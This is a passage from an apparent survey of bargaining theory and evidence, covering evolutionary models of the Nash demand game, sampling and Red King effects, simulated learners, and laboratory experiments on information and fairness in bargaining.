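An earlier simulation was more stable. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, Carpenter (2002), in *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, used 1,000 players and no mutations, and made each strategy's share in the next period proportional to its earnings. In most cases his simulated populations closely followed the replicator dynamics, and they reached Ellingsen's stable states if enough players were fair at the start. The contrast suggests that the breakdowns come from continuing mutation and from individual players copying each other, which the replicator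 dynamics leave out.

The breakdowns also depend on sophisticated players being able to recognise their opponents without lowering their own payoffs. If recognition lowered their payoffs even slightly, they would earn less than fair players whenever every bargain ended in an equal split. Selection would then work against the drift that makes the population vulnerable.

### Responding to past demands

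Khan studies players who respond to what others demanded in the previous period, without recognising individual opponents. Each player bargains with everyone else and makes the same demand of all. To choose this demand, a player either applies a personal rule to a random sample of the previous period's demands or copies a demand made by a player with the same rule.

Khan allows any "mildly responsive" rule, meaning that if every demand in the sample is $x$, the player must demand either $x$ or $1-x$. A player who imitates demands $x$, and a player who expects the opponent to demand $x$ again best-responds with $1-x$.

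For a population of these rules to be stable, the rules present must all earn the same, now and in any state that may follow. They must also earn more than any mutant rule, or at least as much for neutral stability. Khan proves that the first requirement forces each player to make the same demand every time, so the players behave as if obstinate even though their rules would let them respond.

No population is strictly stable, and the only neutrally stable state is the one in which everyone demands half. In that state $x$ equals $1-x$, so every permitted rule leads to the same demand, and a mutant can't earn more than anyone else.

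Khan's criterion rules out uneven splits easily. Suppose that six of ten players demand 0.4 and the other four demand 0.6. Everyone earns 0.4, because a player who demands 0.6 reaches a deal with six of the nine others. If one of the four adopts a mutant rule and demands 0.4, that player still earns 0.4, but the other three now earn about 0.47. Khan counts the state as unstable because one of the original rules now earns more than the other. Under the replicator dynamics, however, the players who demand 0.6 would become more common, reach fewer deals and lose this advantage. Khan's result is therefore weaker evidence against uneven splits than it appears.

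It is also consistent with the breakdowns in the simulations. Khan's players can't demand 0.1 from a greedy opponent and 0.5 from everyone else, so a greedy mutant in a population that demands half gets nothing. In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, the equal split failed because many players could recognise a greedy opponent and lower their demands.

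## Learners with unequal information and unequal speed

Khan's bargainers each apply a rule to a sample of past demands, and Khan asks which rules survive. An earlier paper by the economist H. Peyton Young, *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), also uses samples, but it gives everyone the same rule and lets one side see more past demands than the other. The better-informed side gets a larger share in the long run.

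### Bargaining from a sample of the past

Young's model has two populations, here called A and B. In the ten-dollar game, it works as follows.

1. One player from each population meets to divide the money.
2. Each looks at a random sample of recent demands by the other population. A players look at $a$ demands and B players look at $b$.
3. Each treats the sample as the odds on what the opponent will write, and writes the number that earns the most on average against those odds.
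4. Occasionally a player makes a mistake and writes some other number.
5. Both demands go on record, and the oldest ones drop out.

These players can't simulate anyone. They know roughly what people like their opponent have written, but not what this opponent is about to write.

If A players have all written 5 for long enough, every sample of their demands contains only 5s, so B players write 5 too, and the split continues. Any other exact split can sustain itself in the same way. Any of these splits would last forever if players never made mistakes. Rare mistakes occasionally move the populations from one split to another, and the populations spend most of their time at the split that takes the most mistakes to upset.

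### Why the smaller sample concedes

Suppose A players sample 70 demands, B players sample 30, and everyone has been writing 5. A few A players then write 6 by mistake. A B player who sees six 6s among 30 demands expects 5 × 24/30 = 4 dollars from writing 5, which is no more than writing 4 would earn for certain, so six mistakes can make that player switch to 4. If B players keep drawing such samples, their record fills with 4s and A players start writing 6 on purpose.

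The split would move the other way only if an A player saw 14 mistaken 6s, which would lower the average from writing 5 to 5 × 56/70 = 4 dollars. When mistakes are rare, 14 of them close together are much less likely than six.

In general, an A player who has been getting $x$ dollars gives up a dollar after seeing $a/x$ mistakes, and a B player does so after seeing $b/(10-x)$ mistakes. The following table rounds these numbers up.

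| A's share, B's share | Mistakes needed to move A down a dollar | Mistakes needed to move B down a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | 14 | 6 |
| $6, $4 | 12 | 8 |
| $7, $3 | 10 | 10 |
| $8, $2 | 9 | 15 |

The split of 7 and 3 is the hardest to upset. B players concede easily at 5 because each mistake is a large part of a small sample. They become more stubborn as their share falls, because giving up a dollar out of 3 is a bigger sacrifice than giving up one out of 5. Other events can also upset a split, such as a run of very low demands that tempts the other side to ask for much more. If demands must lie between 1 and 9, these events don't change which split lasts longest here.

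Young proved a general version of this. As O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, summarises it, the long-run division approaches Nash's solution weighted by each side's memory as the possible demands become finer. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ measure what money is worth to each side, A's share $x$ is the one that maximises

$$u_A(x)^a\,u_B(10-x)^b.$$

If both sides value money in proportion to its amount, A gets $10a/(a+b)$ dollars, which is 7 dollars in the example. With equal samples, the formula reduces to the product that Nash derived from his axioms, even though Young's players know nothing about what money is worth to each other. If B players dislike risk and value money in proportion to its square root, A's share rises from 7 to about 8.24 dollars, because a cautious player is more willing to give up a dollar to avoid a clash.

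When members of the same population have different memories, the member with the shortest memory determines the result. If a single A player sampled only 10 demands, the formula would give A 2.50 dollars instead of 7. That player concedes after a few mistakes, and if they happen to bargain many times in a row, their concessions fill the record that B players see. Such a run is very unlikely in a large population, but it affects the model's result because Young takes the limit in which mistakes become so rare that any run of ordinary meetings is likely by comparison.

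The same limit also means that populations take a very long time to reach their long-run behavior. O'Connor notes that simulated populations with a reasonably low error rate hardly ever leave a split once they have settled on it, so the split they reach first may matter more than which split is hardest to upset.

A side can also learn about more past demands by having more contacts. O'Connor describes a model by Edoardo Gallo in which bargainers hear about recent demands from their contacts in a network. The less connected side gets a smaller share, for the same reason that a side with a smaller sample does.

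### Players who predict the reply

Young's players expect the future to resemble their sample of past play. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998) add clever players, who work out how an opponent would best respond to the past and then best-respond to that. In their model, cleverness is an advantage in some cases, but Nash's solution remains the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

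The example with samples of 70 and 30 shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the populations have settled on 7 and 3, some B players are clever, and a few B players write 4 by mistake. An ordinary A player would concede only after seeing ten of these mistakes. When a clever B player sees five 4s among 30 past B demands, she reasons that an opponent with the same sample would expect 7 × 25/30 = 5.83 dollars from writing 7 and would prefer a sure 6, so she writes 4 on purpose.

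The clever player predicts a concession before A players are ready to make one. An A player who looks at 70 demands still writes 7, so the clever player gets nothing. But if clever players keep writing 4, the 4s accumulate until A players do concede. Five mistakes are now enough where ten were needed before, and the even split becomes the hardest to upset. If A players had sampled only 30 demands, the clever player would have written 4 only when they were ready to concede anyway, so her cleverness would have made no difference.

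Like the human who writes 9 against the simulator, the clever player gains by predicting how the other side will respond to her own side's demands. Her side benefits even though her prediction is wrong at first.

### When the slower side gets more

The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that fast-evolving species do better than slow ones. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found an exception in models of mutualism, a relationship in which two species benefit each other but may divide the benefits unequally. In these models, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share. In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that a slow-evolving species can in effect commit to threats because it cannot change quickly.

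The effect can appear in a demand game with only two demands. Suppose players may write only 4 or 6, and half of each population starts by writing 6. A 6 succeeds half the time and averages 3 dollars, less than the 4 dollars that a 4 always earns, so both populations begin to switch to 4. Once fewer than a third of one population write 6, writing 6 becomes the better choice for the other. The faster population falls below a third first. The slower one, which still has many members writing 6, then moves back toward 6, while the faster one continues toward 4.

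If the only demands are 2 and 8, speed becomes an advantage. An 8 now averages 4 dollars at the start, compared with 2 dollars for a 2, so both populations begin to switch to 8. Once more than three quarters of the faster population write 8, the slower population does better by writing 2 and switches back. Speed changes from a disadvantage to an advantage where half the high demand equals the low demand, at demands of about 3.33 and 6.67.

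The faster side adjusts first, and whether that helps depends on whether players initially do better by lowering their demands or raising them. O'Connor reports a similar reversal when players can also demand 5. If both populations follow the replicator dynamics, the faster one has the advantage when the lowest demand is below 3, but the slower one has it when the demands are 4, 5 and 6.

Other features of a model can reverse the effect. In a simulation in *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Gokhale, 2013), the slower-evolving species has the advantage when individuals meet in pairs, but not when five interact at once. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) finds that rewards for cooperation, or unequal numbers of partners, can move the advantage from one species to the other.

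### Small groups learn faster

Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* shows that a difference in group size alone can make two groups adjust at different speeds, even if their members are equally able. Suppose 18 people belong to one group and two to another. Every meeting between the groups involves one person from each, so each minority member has nine times as many of these meetings as each majority member. Minority members' earnings therefore depend more on how they treat the other group, so they learn sooner how to treat it.

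O'Connor tests this with simulated bargainers who divide 10 by demanding a low amount, 5 or a high amount. Each bargainer remembers a fixed number of recent encounters with each group and best-responds to those memories. Everyone starts with no memories and picks a first demand at random. She varies the population from 10 to 100, the memory from 2 to 20 encounters, and the majority's share from 50 to 90 per cent across simulations.

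| Conditions in O'Connor's simulations | Group that benefits from the difference in size |
|---|---|
| Low demand of 3, 4 or 4.5 | Majority |
| Low demand of 1 or 2 | Minority, slightly |
| Nine possible demands, from 1 to 9 | Minority, slightly |
| Nine possible demands, risk-averse players | Majority |
| Low demand of 2, risk-averse players | Majority |
| Low demand of 2, high initial demands on strangers from the other group | Majority |

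The majority's advantage can be much larger than the minority's. With a low demand of 4.5, the majority is nearly certain to get the high share under some settings. With a low demand of 2, the minority's advantage is small because most simulations end in an even split, whatever the sizes of the groups.

Risk aversion favours the majority because it lowers initial demands. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to demand any number from 1 to 9. A player who values money in proportion to its amount does best by demanding 5. With the utility function O'Connor uses, $3\ln(x+1)$, the best demand is 3. Minority members settle into these low demands first, and majority members then learn that they can ask for more.

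A hostile start has a similar effect. O'Connor lets players with no experience of the other group demand the high amount with some probability and otherwise choose at random. With a 90 per cent majority and a low demand of 3, raising that probability increases the share of simulations in which the majority gets the high amount, from 20 to about 85 per cent. Minority members face hostile demands more often than majority members do, and adapt to them before the majority has learned much about the minority.

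*Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) finds that caution matters in the same way in games where players can fight over a resource. From neutral starting conditions, majorities have the advantage when fighting greatly reduces the players' payoffs, and minorities have it when the reduction is small. When fighting causes large losses, it is better to give way at first, and the group that learns faster gives way sooner.

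These results depend on how the players learn. O'Connor notes that Bruner's effect disappears in a standard model in which players switch to the current best response at the same rate however much they would gain, because both groups then adjust equally fast. It returns in her simulations because minority members replace their memories of the other group more often. She started players with no memories because she found that random ones would have skewed their initial demands.

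### Accuracy and steadiness

Young's and O'Connor's results seem at first to conflict. Players with more information about the other side get more in Young's model, but in O'Connor's, minority members often get less even though they have fresher information about the other group.

O'Connor argues that the effects of unequal information and unequal speed both depend on how readily a side changes its demand. A sample of 70 gives a player a more accurate picture of the other side than a sample of 30, but it also makes the player less likely to change its demand. Young attributes the advantage of better-informed agents to this steadiness, writing that they are "less likely to respond to mistakes by the other side". In O'Connor's simulations, both groups remember the same number of encounters, but the minority replaces its memories faster and so changes its demands sooner. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's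 model, neither species has beliefs, so predictive accuracy plays no role.

If A players in Young's model ignored the record and always wrote 7, they would have no information, yet B players would learn to write 3. Like other obstinate players, they would get nothing if B players were equally obstinate about 5. Information helps a side find a demand that the other side will accept, whereas steadiness helps it keep a good split once it has one. Steadiness is less useful before a split has formed because the faster side can then be the first to claim the larger share, as the games with low demands of 1 and 2 show.

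Players who predict perfectly can also be hard to shift from an established split. Suppose perfect simulators that follow the yielding policy replace the A players, while B players still sample 30 past demands. At the 7–3 split, a B player who writes 4 by mistake gets 4 dollars, because the simulator writes 6. The next B player writes 3, and the simulator writes 7 again. A few 6s on record don't lead B players to write 4, because 4 has a higher expected payoff than 3 only if at least 23 of the 30 demands in their sample are 6s.

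B players can upset the 7–3 split with fewer mistakes if ten of them write 9. The simulators respond with ten 1s, and a B player who sees these in a sample of 30 expects 9 × 10/30 = 3 dollars from writing 9, the same as from writing 3. If the simulators also make occasional mistakes, ten mistaken 8s would lead B players to write 2. Every other whole-dollar split takes fewer than ten mistakes to upset, so in the long run the simulators usually get 7 dollars. They get the larger share even though they yield to every demand they foresee, because B players learn from what the simulators have written without working out the policy behind it.

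### Learning one opponent over sixty rounds

Young's players learn about a population and may never meet the same person twice. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, the same two artificial players divide 10 Czech crowns in each of 60 rounds. A modelling-type player predicts the opponent's next demand from both players' demands in the previous round and plans ten rounds ahead.

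This player doesn't care only about money. If it earns $z$ crowns in a round in which the players demand $d_A$ and $d_B$, its reward is

$$(1-\omega)z-\omega\,|10-(d_A+d_B)|.$$

The weight $\omega$ runs from 0, for a player that wants only money, to 1, for a player that wants only to make the demands add up to 10. The simulations cover eleven values of $\omega$.

Some modelling players face an opponent that follows a fixed rule with random variation. The opponent usually divides its last demand by the sum of both players' demands and aims for that share of the 10 crowns. If both players demanded 3, for example, it aims for 5. But if it demanded 5 or less and the two demands totalled more than 10, it aims to repeat its demand.

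The modelling player can start from one of three prior models:

- a uniform model, in which the opponent is equally likely to write any number
- a heuristic model, which has the form of the opponent's actual rule but allows for more random variation
- a pre-trained model, built from 30 preliminary rounds against the opponent

A learner counts how often each demand has followed each pair of previous demands and uses these counts to adjust its predictions. The following table shows average earnings in crowns over 60 rounds for each value of $\omega$.

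| Players | A's earnings | B's earnings | Compatible demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses the heuristic model without learning, B follows the fixed rule | 130.55 | 141.55 | 52% |
| A learns from a uniform prior, B follows the fixed rule | 180.91 | 184.55 | 66% |
| Both use a uniform model without learning | 219.12 | 219.12 | 77% |
| Both learn from a uniform prior | 267.38 | 267.38 | 92% |
| Both learn from pre-trained priors | 282.40 | 282.64 | 97% |

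Learning raises A's earnings against the fixed rule by about 50 crowns, but it also raises B's by 43, and B still earns slightly more. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding clashes, which helps both players. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation* explains that, without learning, A earns less than B because A tries to coordinate using an inaccurate model, while B doesn't try to coordinate. A's efforts therefore benefit B more than A.

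These averages are weak evidence about whether prediction raises earnings, because they include players that put little or no weight on their own earnings. The comparison between the heuristic and uniform priors is also confounded, since only the player with the uniform prior learned. Pre-training has a clearer benefit when both players learn, raising their combined earnings from about 535 to 565 crowns out of a possible 600. This is probably because there are 81 possible pairs of previous demands, so a player that starts with a uniform prior can't observe what follows most of them in 60 rounds. Both players are the same type in the last three rows, so those rows can't show whether the better predictor earns more.

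Repetition also gives a player a reason to refuse a demand that it would accept in a single game. Suppose B follows the fixed rule without random variation and is about to write 6. A modelling player that cares only about money can write 4 in every round and earn 40 crowns over ten rounds. If it writes 9 in the first round, the demands clash and it earns nothing in that round. B's 6 was 40 per cent of the total demanded, so B writes 4 next. The modelling player can then write 6 in each of the other nine rounds and earn 54 crowns in total.

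Even a player that follows CDT would refuse here, because refusing causes B to demand less later. A simulator that had predicted a 9 in the one-shot game had no such reason to write 5. But the modelling player needs an accurate model to know when refusing will work. If B were writing 5 instead of 6, it would respond to the clash by writing 5 again, and the modelling player would have wasted a round by writing 9.

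An opponent that also learns can use the same method. If it notices that the modelling player gives way after each clash, it can accept a few lost rounds to establish a higher demand.

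## Experiments with people who know different things

A bargainer who will meet the same opponent again can refuse a low share now to get a better one later. In laboratory experiments, people also refuse low shares when they are randomly given a new partner each round and have little to gain from refusing. A player who demands a large share and expects the other person to accept the rest therefore risks being refused, which wouldn't happen with a simulated opponent that yields.

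### When the first demand may be seen

Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, varied the chance that the second player learns the first player's demand. Sixty participants in Berlin, most of them students, played 60 rounds, dividing 100 points in each. Half of the participants moved first in every round. The first player named a demand knowing only the probability $w$ that the second player would see it. If the second player saw the demand, they could accept it and take the rest, or reject it and leave both with nothing. Otherwise, they named their own demand, and the usual rules of the demand game applied.

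The probability $w$ has the same role as the simulator's accuracy. If second players accept every demand they see and otherwise ask for half, the threshold for demanding 90 is again 5/9.

Fischer and colleagues derive a smoother prediction, in which second players who see nothing also give way. They use risk dominance, a criterion that selects the equilibrium that is safest for players who are unsure which one the other expects. If second players accept everything they see, the first player should demand $100/(2-w)$. This is the demand $x$ that maximises Nash's product with a reduced weight on the second player's gain:

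$$x\,(100-x)^{1-w}.$$

| Chance that the demand is seen | Predicted first demand | Average first demand | Average demand of second players who saw nothing | Bargains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 6% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 4% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 47.8 | 19% |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 44.9 | 24% |

First players demanded more when the second player was more likely to see the demand. Most of the increase came as that probability went from 30 to 70 per cent, a range that contains the 5/9 threshold. But their average demand rose by only 8 points from the lowest probability to the highest, compared with the 38 points predicted by risk dominance. By contrast, second players who saw nothing asked for slightly less when the first player had expected them to see the demand.

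The larger demands didn't raise first players' earnings. By a rough calculation from the averages, first players earned about 47 points a round when the chance of their demand being seen was 10 per cent and about 43 when it was 90 per cent. Second players' earnings dropped much further, from about 46 points to about 33. When the chance was 90 per cent, second players rejected 22 per cent of the demands they saw, which would have left them a third of the points on average.

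First players also demanded less as they gained experience. When the chance of being seen was 90 per cent, their demands fell by about a tenth of a point per round, or more than 6 points over the session. The number of first players who typically asked for half, regardless of the probability, rose from six of 30 in the first 20 rounds to 13 in the last 20.

### Choosing not to look

In Berlin, a random draw determined whether the second player saw the first player's demand. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, let second players choose whether to see it. Their 254 participants in Copenhagen played 15 rounds of a sequential demand game, dividing 100 points in each round. The second player named a number even after seeing the first demand.

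In the main condition, before the first player made a demand, the second player chose whether to see it, and the first player knew what the second had chosen. Fewer than 40 per cent of second players declined to look in the first round, but more than 85 per cent declined by the end. They became more likely to decline if declining had earned them more in earlier rounds.

In another condition, second players made the same choice in secret, and an average of only 18 per cent declined. The table below shows second players' average earnings in the two conditions.

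| | Second player looks | Second player declines |
|---|---|---|
| **First player knows which** | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| **First player doesn't know which** | 33.7 | 21.4 |

Second players who looked openly earned 15 points less than those who openly declined, while those who looked in secret earned 12 points more than those who secretly declined. A simulator likewise benefits from its ability to predict but is hurt by its reputation for predicting. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of looking, because the second players chose whether to look, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. But the first players' demands support the same explanation, since they averaged 63.3 when the first player knew the other would look and 49.6 when the first player knew the other wouldn't.

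Second players earned less when they looked, but first players averaged about 46 points either way, because more bargains failed when the second player looked. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reports agreements in 356 of 382 bargains when the second player openly declined to look, but in only 120 of 158 when the second player openly looked.

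### Moving first without being seen

When the second player declined to look, the two still moved in a known order, but going first gave no advantage. First players demanded 49.6 on average and second players 50.2, and nearly nine in ten players in each role demanded exactly half.

In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez found that the order of unseen moves does affect play in two other games, ultimatum bargaining and a coordination game, but "only weakly". They consider a theory they call virtual observability, in which players respond to the order of moves partly as if they could see the first one.

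Poulsen and Roos tested for a similar effect on second players' decisions about whether to look at the first player's demand. In one condition, second players decided before the first player made a demand. In another, they decided after the demand but before seeing it. The first player couldn't observe the decision in either case, so in theory the timing shouldn't matter. Slightly more second players declined to look when they decided before the demand, but the difference faded over the session.

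### How often people refuse

In theory, first players in the sequential game should ask for 99 or 100 points, but they asked for about 60. Whether this was generous depends on what larger demands would have earned. Poulsen and Roos ran a condition in which the second player always saw the first player's demand. They report how often second players responded to large demands by asking for more than was left, which gave both players nothing. The other two columns of the table are calculated from these rates.

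| First player's demand | Second players who refused | First player's average | Refusals needed to make 50 equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 22% | 51 | 23% |
| 70 | 32% | 48 | 29% |
| 75 | 35% | 49 | 33% |
| 80 | 70% | 24 | 38% |

When first players demanded 65, 70 or 75, second players refused almost exactly often enough to cancel the gain from asking for more than half. A responder following Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers would deliberately refuse at about these rates. The second players presumably had no such rule in mind, and Poulsen and Roos attribute the refusals to concerns about fairness and reciprocity. But as a group, they gave first players about the same odds as a simulator that follows the rule.

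Because of these refusals, a first player who wanted only money had little reason to ask for much more than half. Poulsen calculates that the best demand was 60 when the second player always saw it, and 65 when the second player had openly chosen to look. When second players decided in secret whether to look, after the first player's move, the best demand fell to 50, because about 11 per cent of them didn't look and tended to ask for half, which was incompatible with any larger demand.

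### When only one player knows the sum

In the experiments described so far, both players knew how much money there was to divide. Suppose instead that the sum is equally likely to be 4 or 10 dollars, and only one player knows which. Both players write down their demands at the same time.

If the uninformed player demands 2 dollars and the informed player expects this, the informed player asks for 2 dollars when the sum is small and 8 when it is large. Every bargain succeeds, so the uninformed player gets 2 dollars and the informed player averages 5. If both expect the uninformed player to demand 5 dollars, they can divide only the larger sum, so half the bargains fail and each player averages 2.50 dollars.

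Either outcome can be an equilibrium. In the first, an uninformed player who asked for more than 2 dollars would cause a clash whatever the sum. In the second, the informed player might ask for 2 dollars when the sum is small and 5 when it is large. The uninformed player could then get 2 dollars for certain, but does better on average by asking for 5 and getting it half the time.

If both players had known the sum and split it equally, each would have averaged 3.50 dollars. Compared with that, private knowledge earns the informed player 1.50 dollars more if the uninformed player plays safe, and 1 dollar less if the uninformed player holds out for half of the larger sum. The uninformed player earns 50 cents more by holding out than by playing safe, but only if the informed player expects the holdout.

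The informed player does even worse if they also see the other's demand before answering and always take what is left. The uninformed player can count on this and demand 9 dollars, which succeeds half the time and earns them 4.50 dollars on average, while the informed player averages 50 cents.

### Buyers and sellers with hidden values

Most of the experimental evidence on sums of unknown size comes from ultimatum games. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2023) reviews earlier studies in which only the proposer or only the responder knew how much there was to divide. These studies generally found lower offers and higher acceptance rates than when both sides knew. But their set-ups differed, so comparing them doesn't show how much each side's information matters.

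In one experiment, Huang and colleagues varied what both buyers and sellers knew. They recruited 374 participants at Wharton and Stanford to trade for 30 rounds with changing partners. The good was worth 70 or 90 points to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 points to supply, each with equal odds. The buyer offered a price, and the seller accepted or refused. Buyers always knew their own value and sellers their own cost, but only players who also knew the other's figure could work out the total they were dividing.

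The researchers measured inequality as the buyer's gain minus the seller's, divided by their combined gain. For example, if a buyer with a value of 90 pays 55 to a seller with a cost of 30, the buyer gains 35 and the seller 25, so inequality is 10 out of 60, or about 17 per cent. Refusals and prices that give the seller more than half of the combined gain count as zero. The results below are from the last ten rounds.

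| Who knows the sum | Inequality | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2% | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% |
| Seller only | 20.1% | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Buyer only | 20.6% | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 25.0% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% |

Inequality doubled when one side didn't know the sum, and it hardly mattered which side. Buyers took a larger share even when only the seller knew the sum, so the increase can't come only from informed players taking advantage of uninformed ones.

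Two things help to explain this. First, when sellers didn't know the buyer's value, buyers with a value of 90 made offers similar to those of buyers with a value of 70. Buyers with the higher value who knew the seller's cost offered about 7 points less when the seller didn't know their value. Second, sellers overestimated how often a low offer came from a buyer with a low value.

The other change concerns buyers who didn't know the seller's cost. These buyers could make a poor offer without realising it, and sellers seem to have taken this into account. Sellers with a cost of 30 who didn't know the buyer's value were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given price if the buyer didn't know their cost. Offers also fell when only the buyer was uninformed. Huang and colleagues suggest that these buyers may have acted as if the seller's cost were 10.

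Knowing the sum helped sellers more than buyers. Sellers earned 3 to 5 per cent more of the sum when they knew the buyer's value. Buyers gained almost nothing from knowing the seller's cost when the seller was uninformed, and when the seller was already informed, that knowledge lowered the buyer's share from 53.8 to 49.2 per cent. The evidence for this loss is fairly weak (it is significant only at the 10 per cent level), but it suggests that a proposer can do worse by being known to have information, even when that information isn't a prediction of the other player's choice.

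Everyone in this experiment knew which side was informed, and the share of refused offers stayed between 11 and 14 per cent. Huang and colleagues contrast this with one of Roth's lottery experiments, in which bargainers disagreed more often when it wasn't common knowledge who knew what.

These findings don't apply directly to two players who write demands at the same time. A seller sees the offer and can accept it without risk of a clash, whereas an informed player in the simultaneous game has to guess what the other will ask for. The ultimatum results are more relevant to the case in which the uninformed player writes 9 and the informed player sees it.

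### The pull of the even split

People may also make little use of an advantage that doesn't come from private information. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, told both players everything about the stakes and varied the fallback payment each would receive if they failed to agree. The 176 participants, in Aberdeen, bargained in pairs over 10 pounds. Before each bargain, they spent five minutes using a key to convert strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15 pence to the player's fallback payment. Some players had longer strings than others, so the fallback payments usually differed.

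Standard theory predicts that each player gets their own fallback plus half of whatever the deal adds. If the fallbacks are 4 and 2 pounds and the deal adds 4 pounds, the players should get 6 and 4 pounds. Each extra pound in a player's fallback should therefore raise that player's share by 50 pence and lower the opponent's by 50 pence.

Half of the participants played the demand game. The player with the higher fallback had 4.33 pounds on average and the other had 2.53, so they should have received about 5.90 and 4.10. They demanded 5.63 and 4.83, which add up to more than 10, and only 62 per cent of bargains succeeded. In the successful ones, the stronger player received 5.07 pounds on average and the weaker player 4.40.

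The other participants could exchange proposals for two minutes. They agreed 80 per cent of the time, and the stronger player averaged 5.60 pounds in those agreements, much closer to the predicted 5.86.

Anbarci and Feltovich expected the even split to be less attractive when one player's fallback was above 5 pounds, since that player would lose money by agreeing to it. One player had a fallback that high in about a quarter of bargains. The following table shows how strongly demands responded to the two fallbacks, as a percentage of the response that theory predicts.

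| | Demand game | Free exchange of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither fallback is above half the sum** | 27% | 67% |
| **One fallback is above half the sum** | 70% | 82% |

In the demand game, 54 per cent of agreements were even splits when neither fallback was above half, compared with 5 per cent when one was.

Anbarci and Feltovich don't try to determine whether the even split attracts players because it is fair or because it is an obvious point of agreement. But a taste for fairness can't easily explain why the response was so much weaker in the demand game than in free bargaining, even though the fallbacks were similar. In free bargaining, a player can ask for 6 pounds, see the other refuse, and settle for less before time runs out. In the demand game, each player has only one chance, and the other is most likely to expect a demand for half.

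The refusals in Copenhagen limited first players in a different way, because the second players had seen the demand and knew that refusing it would cost them money. Demanding half reduces the risk of both a clash and a deliberate refusal. Players in Berlin and Copenhagen could also split evenly in every round, and a failed bargain left both with nothing. First players might have asked for more if one of the two players could have got more than half without a deal.
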